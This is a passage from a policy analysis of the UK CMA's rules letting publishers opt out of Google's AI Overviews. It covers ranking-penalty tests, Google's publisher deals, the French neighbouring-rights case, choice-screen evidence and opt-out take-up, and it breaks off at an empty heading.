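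The CMA's *Notice under section 84(3) of the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act* also requires Google to explain what it has done to avoid penalising publishers. The first report, due in January, covers the six months to 3 December, but paragraph 9 was in force only on the last day of that period. The report due in July will be the first to cover the rule in operation for more than a day. The notice does not specifically require Google to compare the rankings of sites that have opted out with those of sites that have not.

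Google can still promote the benefits of not opting out and negotiate with publishers over their use of the controls. Tobitt (2026) reported in *'Travesty' if publishers don't take up chance to opt out of Google* that new deals with Google prevent publishers from opting out.

### Top Stories inside AI Overviews

In the summer of 2026 Google began placing some of its Top Stories rows of news links inside AI Overviews. Shehata (2026), in *Top Stories in AI Overviews*, reported how often this happened in searches for trending news tracked by his company, NewzDash. When Google showed Top Stories, the row was inside the AI Overview in 17.46 per cent of UK cases and 15.5 per cent of US cases. For entertainment news in the UK the figure was 31.52 per cent, and for health news it was zero. Google never showed the row both inside and outside the AI Overview at once.

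NewzDash sells tracking software to news publishers and did not publish its sample size. Search Engine Journal noted that The Washington Post's head of search had seen the same pattern, though only anecdotally.

Shehata infers from Google's help page that a publisher who opts out will almost certainly lose its place in the embedded row. Nobody had tested this by July, and Wilson-Beales (2026) wrote on 1 December in *Google has revealed its AI click data. Here's what I found* that Google still had not confirmed it. Google could drop only the excluded publisher from the row, or go back to a separate row for that search.

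Suppose a UK news site gets a fifth of its search clicks from Top Stories. If 17.46 per cent of Top Stories rows are inside AI Overviews and attract as many clicks as the others, roughly 3.5 per cent of the site's search clicks are at risk. For an entertainment site that relies equally on Top Stories, the figure would be about 6.3 per cent. The true figures may be higher because a row inside an AI Overview is nearer the top of the page, but nobody has published click rates for these rows. Wilson-Beales found no statement of whether Google's new click figures for AI features include Top Stories links.

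Google could reasonably call this a consequence of opting out, since a site that leaves AI Overviews cannot keep its links there. The excluded site remains eligible for every separate Top Stories row. Google may have moved the row to help publishers, who complain that AI answers push their links down the page.

Google arguably penalizes publishers who opt out by moving the row of headlines and links into the AI box. The row existed for years before AI Overviews and needs no AI-written text. The order lets publishers refuse training and grounding, and showing a headline is neither. Moving the row gives publishers more to lose by opting out, without changing any ranking signal. Google moved it within weeks of starting to test the opt-out, though the timing alone does not show a motive.

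Paragraph 9 offers little help here because it protects publishers only in search "outside of search generative AI features". The fair ranking requirement offers more because, according to the CMA's notes, it covers unpaid results in Top Stories and results inside AI features. Read literally, it bars Google from 17 December from keeping a site out of a news row inside an AI answer because the site has opted out. But that reading would also stop Google from acting on the opt-out when it picks links for the AI answer itself, which would defeat the control. The CMA calls the two requirements complementary, and its notes do not cover a news row inside an AI answer.

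A publisher that opts out should lose its place only in the parts of the page that depend on generated text, and the CMA could say so in its notes. Google could then either leave excluded publishers in the embedded row or put the row back outside the AI Overview. This would not settle every case, since Google could add AI-written summaries to the row, but it would stop Google from making ordinary news links subject to the opt-out just by moving them into the AI Overview.

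The Discover feed raises the same problem on a larger scale. Shehata says that many of the publishers his company works with get 70 per cent or more of their Google traffic from it. Google is adding AI summaries and groups of related stories to the feed, and a publisher cannot refuse the summary and still keep its link in the group. In June Chris Dicker, who runs Candr Media Group, worried that Google would bundle Discover into the opt-out, knowing that many publishers could not then afford to opt out (Digiday's *Google’s AI opt-out leaves publishers with a choice they can’t safely use*). As Google turns more of the feed into AI features, opting out of those features comes closer to opting out of Discover.

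### Testing for a ranking penalty

A publisher whose traffic falls after it opts out cannot tell from total traffic whether Google has demoted it, because leaving AI answers itself removes some clicks. But the setting can differ between directories, so the publisher can compare directories that are opted out with those that are not.

Suppose the newspaper keeps its recipes in two similar directories, one for baking and one for main courses. It excludes the baking recipes and leaves the main courses in. It counts clicks from Google for four weeks before the change and four weeks after, skipping the first week while the setting takes effect. The numbers here are invented:

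| Clicks in four weeks | Baking (excluded), before | Baking, after | Main courses (included), before | Main courses, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Links inside AI answers | 1,500 | 0 | 1,500 | 1,500 |
| Ordinary links, searches with an AI answer | 4,500 | 4,000 | 4,500 | 4,050 |
| Ordinary links, searches with no AI answer | 4,000 | 3,600 | 4,000 | 3,680 |
| Total | 10,000 | 7,600 | 10,000 | 9,230 |

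Baking lost 24 per cent of its clicks and main courses lost about 8 per cent. Nearly all of that gap comes from the 1,500 clicks that the newspaper gave up by leaving AI answers, though an editor could easily mistake it for a penalty. Clicks on ordinary links on pages with an AI answer don't reliably show a penalty either, because the answer above them may have changed now that it no longer uses the newspaper's recipes.

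The comparison is cleaner for searches with no AI answer, where clicks on the baking recipes fell by 10 per cent and clicks on the main courses fell by 8 per cent. If baking clicks had also fallen by 8 per cent, those recipes would have received 3,680 clicks instead of 3,600, a shortfall of about 2 per cent.

That shortfall could easily be due to chance. If clicks arrive independently, the standard error of the comparison is the square root of the sum of the reciprocals of the four counts, or about 3.2 per cent. The usual margin of error is twice that, a little over 6 per cent. The test therefore gives no evidence of a penalty, but it could not rule out a small one. If baking had received only 3,000 clicks, the shortfall would be 18 per cent and the newspaper would have evidence to take to the CMA.

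Raw traffic can also hide a penalty. Some regular readers who no longer find the newspaper's recipes in AI answers may click on its ordinary links instead, and their visits could offset those lost to a demotion elsewhere.

The newspaper has to identify the searches itself, by running its most important ones regularly or paying a tracking company. It should keep only those that showed no AI answer in either period, and record its position on the page for each. If the position holds but clicks fall, the cause may be the display, such as a missing picture or a shorter snippet. Repeating the comparison for American readers would test for retaliation abroad.

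If Google demoted the whole site because part of it had opted out, both directories would fall together and comparing them would not reveal the penalty. To detect it, the newspaper would need figures from similar newspapers that had not opted out. A ranking update that happened to hurt baking sites could also look like a penalty, so the newspaper should later swap the two directories' settings and see whether the shortfall moves with the opt-out.

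A trade body could get a much more precise answer by pooling results. If 50 newspapers ran the same test, the margin of error would shrink to about 1 per cent, or somewhat more because a Google update can affect all their recipes at once. A consistent shortfall would be strong evidence that opting out lowers rank. It would not show that Google intended this, which matters under paragraph 9, or that its systems had used the opt-out, which matters under the fair ranking requirement. The CMA would need Google's own records to establish either. It could also ask Google to run an experiment that publishers cannot. Google already tests ranking changes on live searches, according to the CMA's *Fair Ranking Conduct Requirement* (2026), so it could rank the same searches for two random groups of users and hide the list of opted-out sites from its systems for one of them. Any difference between the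 groups would reveal direct use of the opt-out, though not a second-order effect.

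## Preventing commercial deals from cancelling the opt-out

A publisher can opt out, keep its full place in search and still lose money, because Google pays some publishers under private agreements and chooses whom to pay. If those payments depend on staying in AI answers, the publishers whose content matters most to Google may never use the opt-out. Google has already faced a French law that let publishers withhold permission to use their content, and the dispute over it lasted more than four years.

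### The French press publishers' case

In April 2019 the EU adopted a copyright directive that gave press publishers a right over online uses of their articles. France wrote this right into national law that July, and it took effect on 24 October. It is called a neighbouring right because it exists alongside the journalist's copyright and belongs to the publisher or news agency. Search engines now needed a licence to show more than a link and a very short extract. The French law based payment on a search engine's direct and indirect revenue from the content, and required the search engine to provide the information needed to calculate it.

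A month before the law took effect, Google announced that it would stop showing snippets and pictures from press sites in France unless the publishers licensed them for free. It argued that it did not sell places in its results and that publishers already gained from the visits it sent them. Publishers could refuse, but Google could then lawfully show only a headline and link. In its own research, Google had estimated that such a listing would cut their traffic by 45 per cent. Most publishers signed. According to the French competition authority, the Autorité de la concurrence, they received no payment and licensed Google to show more of their content than before.

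Two publishers' associations and the news agency AFP complained, and on 9 April 2020 the authority issued an interim order. The authority thought Google had probably abused its dominant position by imposing unfair terms and sidestepping the purpose of the law. Google had to negotiate in good faith, within three months, with any publisher or agency that asked, and payment had to be backdated to October 2019. During the talks, Google had to keep showing publishers' content as before and could not let the talks affect their ranking or its other business with them.

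In July 2021 the authority fined Google €500 million for disobeying this order. Google had steered the talks towards a new partnership based on News Showcase, a product in which publishers choose stories for panels in Google News, and had not valued the neighbouring right separately. It had also counted only the advertising revenue from search pages that displayed the content, leaving out the indirect revenue the law mentioned. The information it supplied was incomplete and late.

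In June 2022, Google made commitments that were binding for five years. It promised to give publishers the information they needed, make an offer within three months and accept arbitration if the talks failed. An independent trustee would monitor its compliance. In March 2024, the authority fined Google another €250 million for breaking several of these commitments, including the one to cooperate with the trustee. Google did not contest the facts.

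The 2024 decision also covered AI training. Google had trained the model behind its chatbot Bard, later renamed Gemini, on content from publishers and news agencies without telling them or the authority. Until Google introduced the Google-Extended opt-out in September 2023, publishers could refuse this use only by blocking Google's crawling, which would also have removed them from search. The authority objected that this had made it harder for publishers to negotiate payment. It did not decide whether the neighbouring right covers AI training.

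The French right did eventually bring publishers some money. Google said in 2024 that it had licences with 280 French publishers and paid them tens of millions of euros a year. But publishers had found the right hard to use, for reasons that had little to do with its wording. A publisher that refused a free licence would have lost its snippets at once, while any payment was years away. One newspaper's refusal had almost no effect on Google, which could show other newspapers' snippets in the same results. Google also held the figures needed to work out what the content was worth. After Google bundled the right into its Showcase partnership, a publisher could not tell how much of the money was for the right, or sell the right separately.

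The UK ban on penalties in ranking and display addresses the threat to snippets. The French order went further by protecting publishers' other business with Google during the talks, but the UK order has no express rule of that kind.

### From Showcase to the AI deals

When Google launched Showcase in 2020, it promised publishers worldwide $1 billion over three years. National newspapers and larger regional groups in the UK each received £1 million or more a year, according to *The prisoner's dilemma* (Ponsford, 2026), an article in the trade publication Press Gazette. Payments were most generous in Australia, where lawmakers had pressed Google hardest. Many in the industry see Showcase as a way to buy goodwill and head off regulation.

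Google announced its AI deals on 10 December 2025, the day after the European Commission opened its investigation into Google's use of publishers' content. The Guardian and The Washington Post were among the first to sign, and the Financial Times followed in February 2026 (Tobitt, 2026, *Google promises 'more focused deals' with news publishers*). FT chief executive Jon Slade said the paper was licensing its journalism "into a series of AI pilot projects" and praised Google's willingness to listen. The pilot left out smaller outlets, some of which had worse traffic problems than the publishers included, according to PPC Land's *Google tests AI article summaries for select publishers amid traffic concerns*.

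Google says it is paying for "extended display rights and content delivery methods like APIs", meaning direct feeds from a publisher's systems to its own. It gave UK lawmakers a similar account before the Search Console control existed. Digiday's *The Rundown* reports that Roxanne Carter, Google's head of copyright policy, said the company would pay for controlled access, such as archives, data feeds and work that publishers had opted out of training, but not to train on open web pages. On this account, an opt-out could give a publisher something to sell, because Google would have to pay for material it could no longer take from the open web.

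Reports of the actual terms point the other way. No contract is public, so it matters who is making each claim:

| Claim about the AI deals | Basis |
|---|---|
| Google pays for enhanced content rights, specialised delivery and experimental AI features | Google's statement to Press Gazette, August 2026 |
| More than 200 publications worldwide have joined | The same statement |
| The Financial Times has licensed its journalism for AI pilots | Its chief executive, in public |
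| The terms cover AI training, grounding and AI Mode | Ponsford, without naming a source |
| The terms are take-it-or-leave-it and include confidentiality and no-sue clauses | Ponsford, without naming a source |
| The deals last two years, and a publisher can leave on 90 days' notice | Ponsford; the notice period comes from one unnamed publisher |
| The Guardian and the Financial Times each earn single-figure millions a year | Ponsford, without naming a source |
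| Google threatened to exclude publishers that opt out of AI Overviews | Tobitt, citing the New York Post |

The last claim is the most important here, but the evidence for it is second-hand. *'Travesty' if publishers don't take up chance to opt out* (Tobitt, 2026) describes it as a reported threat, under which a publisher could opt out but would lose the money. The article's subheading, however, states that the new deals prevent publishers from opting out, which would make opting out a breach of contract. If publishers can leave on 90 days' notice, the second version would only delay the same outcome by three months.

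Ponsford and Google also describe Showcase differently. Ponsford writes that Google is offering the new deals to all its UK Showcase partners and seeking access for AI as a condition of continued support. Google's reply did not mention the opt-out but said that it continues to renew Showcase agreements, which now cover 2,800 publications in 33 countries. Both accounts could be true if Google offers renewal and the AI deal together.

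Jason Kint, who runs Digital Content Next, the American trade body, called the AI deals "the same playbook" as Showcase. He said publishers would sign because those that have built Showcase money into their annual budgets would probably have to lay off journalists if they lost it, and few can afford to sue Google instead.

### Why publishers sign one by one

An unnamed adviser to major publishers told Ponsford that the offers create a prisoner's dilemma, in which each publisher does better by signing, whatever the others do, but all would do better if they all refused. A newspaper can take the cash whether or not its rivals sign. If it refuses and a rival signs, it gives up the cash and a little traffic, while Google answers readers' questions from the rival's pages.

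The comparison works only if publishers would do better by refusing together. They might, because Google would struggle to answer questions about the day's news without any of the large British newsrooms. But Google could still draw on foreign newspapers, small sites and any broadcaster that did not join them, and nobody knows how many refusals it would take before Google raised its offer. Signing may also be a good deal for titles such as The Guardian and the Financial Times, which depend mostly on readers' payments and so lose less than an advertising-funded newspaper when fewer people click.

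Both had asked the CMA for strong controls in their consultation responses, which they submitted after Google announced its deal with The Guardian. A publisher with a deal still gains from a working opt-out because it can threaten to use it when the deal is up for renewal.

### Whether a conditional payment breaks the UK order

Parliament limited the kinds of conduct requirement that the CMA can impose. For the opt-out and the ban on penalties, the CMA relied on a power to prevent Google from "requiring or incentivising" publishers to use its generative AI alongside its search engine. According to the official notes to the Act, which the CMA quoted in January, the power also applies where a firm pushes users of one part of a designated service towards another part of it. So Google could not avoid these requirements by arguing that AI Overviews are part of search.

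A payment that a publisher loses by leaving AI Overviews is, in ordinary language, an incentive to stay. But the power only determines what the CMA may order. Google has to obey the order itself, and paragraph 9, which bans preventing or penalising opt-outs, does not repeat the word "incentivising". Its examples of a penalty, such as a lower ranking, concern search outside the AI features.

If the reference to search limits the whole rule, a lost payment falls outside it. The more natural reading is that the reference limits only the examples, in which case the rule extends beyond the results page. On that reading, a contract that forbids a publisher to opt out would look very much like an attempt to prevent the opt-out, and cancelling a Showcase payment would look like a penalty.

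The CMA ruled out most of this argument in its notes on the order, where it says that Google does not breach paragraph 9 if it "negotiates an agreement with a publisher" about that publisher's use of the controls. The January draft neither included nor needed this sentence, because it banned only ranking penalties and differences in display. The CMA probably added it because the broader wording adopted in June could have prohibited ordinary licensing.

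Three arguments against a conditional deal remain. First, the exemption applies only to paragraph 9, and the CMA's general expectation that Google will not frustrate the controls has no exception for contracts. A standard offer to every large news publisher, conditional on not opting out, could frustrate the controls more than a single negotiated licence would. Second, the exemption refers to negotiating, and if Ponsford's sources are right that the terms are take-it-or-leave-it, Google is hardly negotiating. Third, the notes record the CMA's interpretation and do not bind a court, though it would be awkward for the CMA to bring a case against Google for relying on them.

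### What Google would be paying for

A ban on all conditional payments would be a mistake. A licence has little value to a buyer if the seller can take the money and withdraw the content the next day. The CMA said the order gave publishers "stronger bargaining power", but a publisher that could not promise to keep its content available would have nothing to bargain with. One large publisher told Ponsford that it planned to sign after weighing the revenue against the traffic it was losing, and another was glad that Google was at least trying to put its use of content on a legal footing.

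The difficulty comes when Google makes payment for something else conditional on a publisher staying in AI answers. Suppose, using invented figures, that Google pays a national newspaper £1 million a year for Showcase, and the newspaper reckons that opting out would be worth £500,000 a year. At renewal, Google offers £1.2 million for Showcase and a promise to stay in AI answers, or nothing at all. The newspaper accepts, because £1.2 million is more than the £500,000 it would gain by opting out. If Google priced the two separately, at £1 million and £200,000, the newspaper would take the Showcase money and opt out, for a total benefit of £1.5 million. The package therefore lets Google buy for £200,000 a permission that the newspaper values at £500,000.

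The £200,000 would be an ordinary price, which the newspaper could turn down. The threat to the other £1 million works as a penalty, with the same effect as a demotion in the rankings that cost the newspaper a similar sum. Google has no duty to run Showcase, and could reasonably say that it may spend its own money as it likes. But the French authority restricted a dominant firm's freedom to withhold a benefit in 2020, when it barred Google from letting talks over the neighbouring right affect its other business with publishers.

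The deals also weaken the opt-outs of publishers who have not signed, because the more newsrooms Google has under contract, the less it needs any other. Small publishers, whom Google does not offer to pay, can still refuse, but they lose the prospect of the whole industry refusing together. This supports the objection in Knight-Georgetown Institute's *KGI Comments on CMA Proposed Conduct Requirements for Google Search* (2026) that the CMA's proposals do not address the causes of Google's market power.

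The CMA could also misread deals between Google and publishers. It will watch for these deals and thinks they could indicate that Google has more reason to pay for content. But Google could equally be paying publishers a modest sum not to use the opt-out. Counting the deals would not distinguish between these explanations, so the CMA would need to know the prices, the conditions and what Google pays comparable publishers that opt out.

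### Possible rules for deals

The CMA could restrict the deals in several ways without banning them or setting the payments itself:

| Rule | What it would stop | How Google might get round it |
|---|---|---|
| No tying | Loss of Showcase or other unrelated payments because a publisher opts out | Close the unrelated programme and move its budget into AI deals |
| Separate prices | Packages in which nobody can tell what the AI permission is worth | Assign nearly the whole sum to the AI permission |
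| Disclosure to the regulator | Conditions that only Google and the publisher know about | Make the threat orally |
| Short terms or easy exit | Publishers locked in after the controls improve | Offer better money for longer commitments |

Requiring separate prices does little by itself. In the invented example, Google could label £1.1 million of the £1.2 million as payment for AI and £100,000 as payment for Showcase, and the newspaper would face almost the same choice as before. Publishers also need a right to accept one item and refuse another. There must also be some check on the prices, such as whether publishers outside the AI deal still get the usual rate for Showcase.

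A ban on tying addresses the problem directly but is hard to enforce. If Google declines to renew an opted-out newspaper's Showcase agreement, it can say that the product no longer needs that newspaper, much as Ticketmaster's owner could always say that another venue had offered better terms. The CMA could make this defence harder by presuming that a payment ending within, say, a year of an opt-out ended because of it, unless Google shows otherwise. Google could still end Showcase for everybody, but it would then at least lose the goodwill of publishers who had not opted out.

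A short deal or a right to leave lets a publisher reconsider once it can withhold single pages and has a few months of click data. Google made many of its offers before publishers had that control and before the opt-out duties took effect on 3 December. But a very short deal is also easy for Google to drop, and one source close to the company told Ponsford they expected the payments to go away because Google was only "renting peace". It is better for the publisher to be able to leave on 90 days' notice while Google commits for the full two years.

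Disclosure is the easiest of the four and should come first. Google's compliance reports must include figures on how many publishers have used the opt-out. The CMA did not expressly require Google to hand over its agreements with publishers, but it can change the reporting requirements by giving Google a further notice. It could ask for a copy of every agreement that mentions the controls, and for separate figures on publishers that have promised not to use them. Without those figures, a low opt-out rate in the July 2027 report might mean that publishers like AI Overviews, that they fear losing traffic, or that Google has paid them to stay. Confidentiality clauses should not prevent this disclosure, because the CMA has formal powers to demand documents.

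The CMA could ban tying by narrowing its notes, which it may update while the order is in force. It could say that the exemption for negotiated agreements covers payment for the use of content in AI, but not the withdrawal of payment for anything else. Google may depart from the notes, so a firm ban would require amending the order. If Ponsford's report of two-year terms is right, the deals publishers signed in summer 2026 will come up for renewal in summer 2028, more than two years before the order expires.

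## Presenting the choice, and the evidence from choice screens

Large publishers can weigh Google's offers with lawyers and traffic figures. Most other site owners will find the opt-out, if at all, as a Search Console setting that Google has already set to "include". Regulators have seen the same problem with consumers, most of whom keep the browser or search engine that came with their device. Since 2010 authorities have tried to change that with choice screens, and economists have measured how many people switched.

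### What happened when regulators ordered a choice

Microsoft built Internet Explorer into Windows in the 1990s, and the share of its main rival, Netscape, fell from over 70 per cent to under 1 per cent within a few years. From 2010 to 2014, under an agreement with the European Commission, Microsoft showed Windows users in Europe a screen listing rival browsers. Internet Explorer lost users in those years, and Margrethe Vestager said in 2019 that Europe had seen such screens work.

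But Internet Explorer was losing users worldwide. Vasquez Duque (2025), in *The Magical Number 2 (Minus Two)*, compared Europe with other rich countries and estimated that the choice screen reduced Internet Explorer's share by about 2 percentage points, give or take 1.5, in the screen's first year. Microsoft failed to show the screen to some 15 million users, but that lapse began after the year he measured.

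A broader remedy had a larger effect in Russia. Under a settlement in 2017, Google ended its exclusive agreements with phone makers, let them install rival search engines and offered Android users a choice between Google, Yandex and Mail.ru. Decarolis, Li and Paternollo (2025), in *Competition and Defaults in Online Search*, estimated by difference-in-differences that Google lost more than 10 points of market share. It also lost more than 10 points in Turkey, where the competition authority ordered no choice screen but required Google to let phone makers negotiate over the default. Huawei, a large seller in Turkey, switched to Yandex.

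The EU's Android screen did far less. In 2018 the Commission fined Google €4.34 billion over the terms it set for Android phone makers. From April 2019, as Decarolis and colleagues describe in their appendix, Google showed users who opened its app store a short list of search apps and another of browsers, which they could add to the apps they already had. From March 2020 people setting up a new Android device had to pick a default search engine, but Google auctioned the other places on the list and charged the winners whenever a user chose them. That tended to favour companies that earned a lot from each user over companies that many users wanted. Google made the places free in September 2021. Google's share fell by less than 1 point.

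An earlier version of the study, Decarolis, Li and Paternollo (2023), estimated the losses at under 2 points in Europe, 7 in Russia and 12 in Turkey. The gap between Europe and the other two is therefore more dependable than the exact figures. In that version's simulations, Google would have lost about 3 points if the European screen had appeared on every Android device, and about the same if the screen had always listed the strongest local rival. Both losses are well below the one in Russia, probably because Yandex was already a familiar brand with a search engine good enough to compete.

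In March 2024 the Digital Markets Act made choice screens compulsory in the EU for browsers and search engines. Vasquez Duque estimates that the law cut Google's share of search by less than 1 per cent and Chrome's share of browsing by less than 2.5 per cent. The effect on Firefox, a small browser made by Mozilla, looks much larger. In *The Effect of Choice Screens on Mobile Browser Usage*, Akesson, Amlani and colleagues (2026) compared Firefox's daily users in the 27 EU countries with those in 43 others. From the fifteenth month onwards, Firefox had 113 per cent more daily users on iPhones than it would otherwise have had, and 12 per cent more on Android.

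Both findings can be right. Firefox averaged fewer than 900,000 daily users on iPhones across the EU, so it could double that number without noticeably reducing the use of Chrome or Safari.

The difference between the two kinds of phone is more useful to anyone designing an opt-out. Apple showed its screen to every iPhone user who opened Safari after an update, whereas Google showed its screen mainly on new devices and usually left Chrome in the row of icons at the bottom of the home screen. In December 2024 Apple removed the "Not Now" button and began replacing Safari in that row with the chosen browser. The estimated effect on iPhones rose from about 59 per cent in the tenth month to about 98 per cent in the thirteenth. The redesign is a plausible cause, although a slow response to the original screen could have produced the same rise.

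Mozilla's *Six Million Selections Later* calls the study's seven researchers independent, but Mozilla employs two of them and supplied the data. The Mozilla piece reports that people selected Firefox on the screens over six million times. The study's estimates imply only about a million extra daily users, so most selections did not create a new daily user.

| Remedy | Who got a choice | Estimated effect | Study |
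|---|---|---|---|
| EU browser screen on Windows, 2010 | Windows users | Internet Explorer down about 2 points in a year | Vasquez Duque |
| Russian Android settlement, 2017 | Android users | Google down over 10 points | Decarolis and colleagues |
| EU Android search screen, 2020 | People setting up new Android devices | Google down less than 1 point | Decarolis and colleagues |
| Turkish contract rules | Phone makers | Google down over 10 points | Decarolis and colleagues |
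| Digital Markets Act browser screens, 2024 | iPhone users, and mainly people with new devices on Android | Firefox up 113 per cent on iPhones and 12 per cent on Android | Akesson and colleagues |

### Defaults, habit and real preference

If a choice screen moves hardly anybody, people may simply like what they have. They may also know too little about the alternatives to pick one. Allcott, Castillo and colleagues (2026), in *Sources of Market Power in Web Search*, designed a field experiment to tell these explanations apart. They recruited 2,354 American desktop users, 96 per cent of whom did most of their searching on Google, and installed software that recorded their searches. They then assigned people at random to different treatments:

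| What the researchers did with Google users | What happened |
|---|---|
| Asked them to choose a default search engine | 1.2 per cent switched to Bing |
| Offered $10 to use Bing for two weeks, then asked them to choose | 58 per cent switched, and 33 per cent of those kept Bing |
| Offered $10 to make Bing the default for two days, then left them alone | 81 per cent accepted. Of those, 66 per cent used Bing after a week and 46 per cent after two months |

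Users' preference for Google explains a good deal of their choices. Nearly all Google users who simply had to choose a search engine stayed with Google, and about a quarter of Google users would not use Bing for two weeks even for $25. Among Bing users who had to choose, 14 per cent switched to Google.

Trying Bing changed many minds, however. About 19 in every 100 people offered the paid trial later chose Bing freely (33 per cent of the 58 who took the trial), against about one in 100 of those whom the researchers only asked. Two-thirds of those who kept Bing said it was better than they had expected, and 57 per cent said they had got used to it. So people can also form a habit around a new product if something gets them to try it.

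The two-day group shows how strong the effect of a default is, because its members could have gone back to Google at any time. Of those who never did, 38 per cent said they preferred Bing and 42 per cent said they had forgotten or couldn't be bothered to switch back. The researchers fitted a model to all these results and concluded that changing the setting is almost no trouble, but that 34 per cent of users are persistently inattentive to it.

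The model also predicts the effects of untried remedies. A choice screen in Chrome would add 1.3 percentage points to Bing's share. Making Bing the default on every browser would add 39 points, but the average user would be $73 a year worse off because many people would be left with a search engine they dislike. Starting everyone on Bing and offering a choice later would take 15 points from Google and leave users about as well off as before.

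Vasquez Duque expected the Digital Markets Act to have little effect because he thought market shares mostly reflected preferences. The experiment suggests that he was only partly right, because people facing a choice screen can act only on what they already believe, and many Google users were wrong about Bing. The sample included only American desktop users who take online surveys, and they were better educated than average. Three of the researchers had worked at Microsoft Research, and another had consulted for Google.

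### Why publishers differ from phone users

Inattention is unlikely to explain what large publishers do, because a newspaper's head of search sets the opt-out for thousands of pages at once, as part of her job. It probably explains most of what small sites do, since a plumber with a website gains very little from thinking about AI answers and reasonably spends no time on it.

Publishers knew as little about search without AI answers as most Google users knew about Bing, and the best way to learn is to try it. Southern (2026), *Google's AI Features Sent One Site An Estimated 21% Of Its Clicks*, describes a site that opted out partly to measure how many clicks it had been getting from those features. Trials like this are worth encouraging, and a trade body could organise them for members who lack the staff.

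Choice screens also gave rival companies a reason to compete for users. Somebody who rejects Safari gets another browser, so the company that makes it has a strong reason to advertise and improve it. In Russia and Turkey, where the default changed most, a strong rival stood to gain. The publisher opt-out lacks this incentive, because a publisher who leaves Google's AI answers doesn't move to a rival service, and hardly anyone makes money by persuading publishers to opt out.

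Low take-up would not prove that the opt-out had failed, because some publishers may want to appear in AI answers. A plumber, for example, may be happy to appear in an answer about leaking taps. But if he has never seen the setting, the fact that he hasn't opted out is not evidence of what he wants.

### The opt-out as a site owner meets it

Google includes every site by default. To opt out, an owner needs a Search Console account and must prove control of the site, usually by uploading a file or adding a record to the domain's settings. A newspaper will have done this years ago, but a small business owner who had someone else build the site may not have the passwords.

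Some owners with an account cannot opt out either. Fernandez (2026) noted in *Google's AI opt-out control is now live on every site* that owners who still did not see the control after the worldwide launch learned only that their site might have too little data, and that Google had published no threshold. The CMA's definition of a publisher has no minimum size, so if Google still hides the control from small sites after 3 December, that would be hard to reconcile with the order.

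Owners also need to know that the choice exists. The CMA's *Google search publisher conduct requirement* (2026) requires Google to publish "clear, comprehensible and user-friendly information" about its use of their content, which helps owners who look for it. Schwartz (2026) reported in *Google Search Console Search Generative AI Control Page Adds Top-Level Notice* that in October Google added a notification for the owner of a whole domain, which appears when somebody sets a different preference for one part of the site. This will help newspapers where several teams share access, but the notification is on the control's own page, so owners who have never opened that page will not see it.

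Google's wording favours staying in. It mentions the visits a site may gain beside the option to include it, and warns beside the option to exclude it, "You won't receive any traffic or impressions from these features." The warning is true, and owners should know it, but Google doesn't mention any reason why somebody might want to leave. Research that Vasquez Duque reviews suggests that people give losses about twice the weight of equal gains, so describing only what owners lose by opting out probably discourages them from doing it.

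The control is also easy to misread. MediaPost's *Google Gives Publishers Opt-Out For AI* wrongly stated in July that the default option keeps a site's content out of AI features. A site owner who wanted to opt out and trusted that article would have left the setting unchanged and stayed in.

How quickly an exclusion takes effect matters mostly for news. It takes a day or two, or longer where Google has stored copies, and by then a breaking story has lost much of its value. The newspaper with the weedkiller report therefore gains little by excluding it after publication, and has to exclude the directory in advance.

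The owner can change the setting back at any time, which makes a trial possible, but Google gives no estimate of how long a site takes to reappear in AI answers. A publisher planning a four-week test would want to know whether that takes two days or two months. The CMA could reasonably ask Google to provide an estimate and publish measurements.

The page-level control due in March 2027 could help small sites as well as large ones if Google builds it as a tag in a page's code. A tag, unlike a Search Console setting, needs no Google account, so companies that host small websites could offer it as a tick-box when a customer sets up a site.

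Apple's success in reaching existing iPhone users suggests another improvement. Google could show both options to every verified owner at their next visit to Search Console, with neither selected and a balanced description of what each would do. Owners in a hurry would pick at random, and some would lose visits by mistake, but making the choice easy to reverse would limit the damage. The prompt would still miss owners without a Search Console account, which is another argument for the tag.

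### How many sites have opted out

Google-Extended, which dates from 2023, shows how far an AI opt-out spreads in about three years. The IPTC's *AI preferences and opt-out signals*, a tracking page run by a standards body for the news industry, covers the robots.txt files of 504 publishers. In November 2026, 29.9 per cent of them blocked Google-Extended:

| Label or crawler | Purpose | Publishers blocking it |
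|---|---|---|
| CCBot | Common Crawl's web archive | 41.3% |
| GPTBot | Training OpenAI's models | 38.1% |
| Google-Extended | Training and grounding outside Google's search | 29.9% |
| OAI-SearchBot | Search in OpenAI's products | 20.0% |
| bingbot | Microsoft's search engine | 1.2% |

About half of the publishers blocked no AI crawlers, while almost a quarter blocked more than 20. Many in the second group probably copied a ready-made list, since few would study that many companies one by one.

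Nearly twice as many publishers block OpenAI's training crawler as block its search crawler, so publishers seem more willing to refuse training than AI search. If they think about Google in the same way, fewer will leave AI Overviews than have refused training. Hardly any give up ordinary search. Cooper and Arnao cite research in which the share of sites blocking Googlebot ranges from under 1 per cent to the very low single digits.

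Big publishers block AI crawlers more often. Search Engine Land cites a Press Gazette finding that 79 per cent of almost 100 leading British and American news sites block at least one crawler or label used for AI training. In the IPTC's wider sample, about 49 per cent block any AI crawler. The two counts use different lists, but the wide gap is consistent with larger publishers giving the choice more attention.

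Nobody outside Google can make a similar count for the 2026 control, because the Search Console setting is visible only to the site's owner and Google, whereas anyone can read a site's robots.txt file. Digital Applied (2026) reports a poll taken before launch, when none of the respondents had used the control. Of some 350 respondents, 33.2 per cent said they would opt out and 41.9 per cent said they would stay in.

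Actual use seems much lower. *Publishers wait for click data before testing Google's AI opt-out* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) quotes Chris Dicker of Candr Media as saying, "Everyone is holding off." The Economist Group's head of generative AI said his team had not yet tested the controls. Publishers were waiting for Google's click figures, which arrived a few days after Black Friday. Whatever the figures show, some will choose not to opt out for commercial reasons.

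If Google's compliance reports give take-up as a single percentage of all sites, the figure will be nearly useless, because a million inactive small sites would outweigh the hundred publishers whose departure Google might notice. The CMA should ask for take-up by size of site and by share of search traffic. It should also ask how many owners have opened the control's page, because those who opened it and stayed in have made a choice, while the rest may not have.

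Google could also measure the effect of the default by showing the two options to a random sample of Search Console owners and comparing their opt-out rate with that of the other owners. Suppose 6 per cent of the owners who see the prompt opt out, against 1 per cent of the others (both figures are invented). About five in every hundred owners would then be staying in only because nobody had asked them. If the two rates were equal, small sites might be content to stay in, or they might know as little about the effects of opting out as most Google users knew about Bing. To find out, Google would have to let some of them try opting out for a few weeks and then ask them again.

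## Whether publishers can afford to opt out

A publisher that opts out of Google's AI answers loses the visits it gets from links inside them. It may win back readers who had read the answers instead of clicking through, but only if the answers disappear, which depends mostly on what other publishers do. Many publishers who know about the opt-out have put off using it because they can't tell whether the possible gain would outweigh the loss.

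### How many clicks AI answers take

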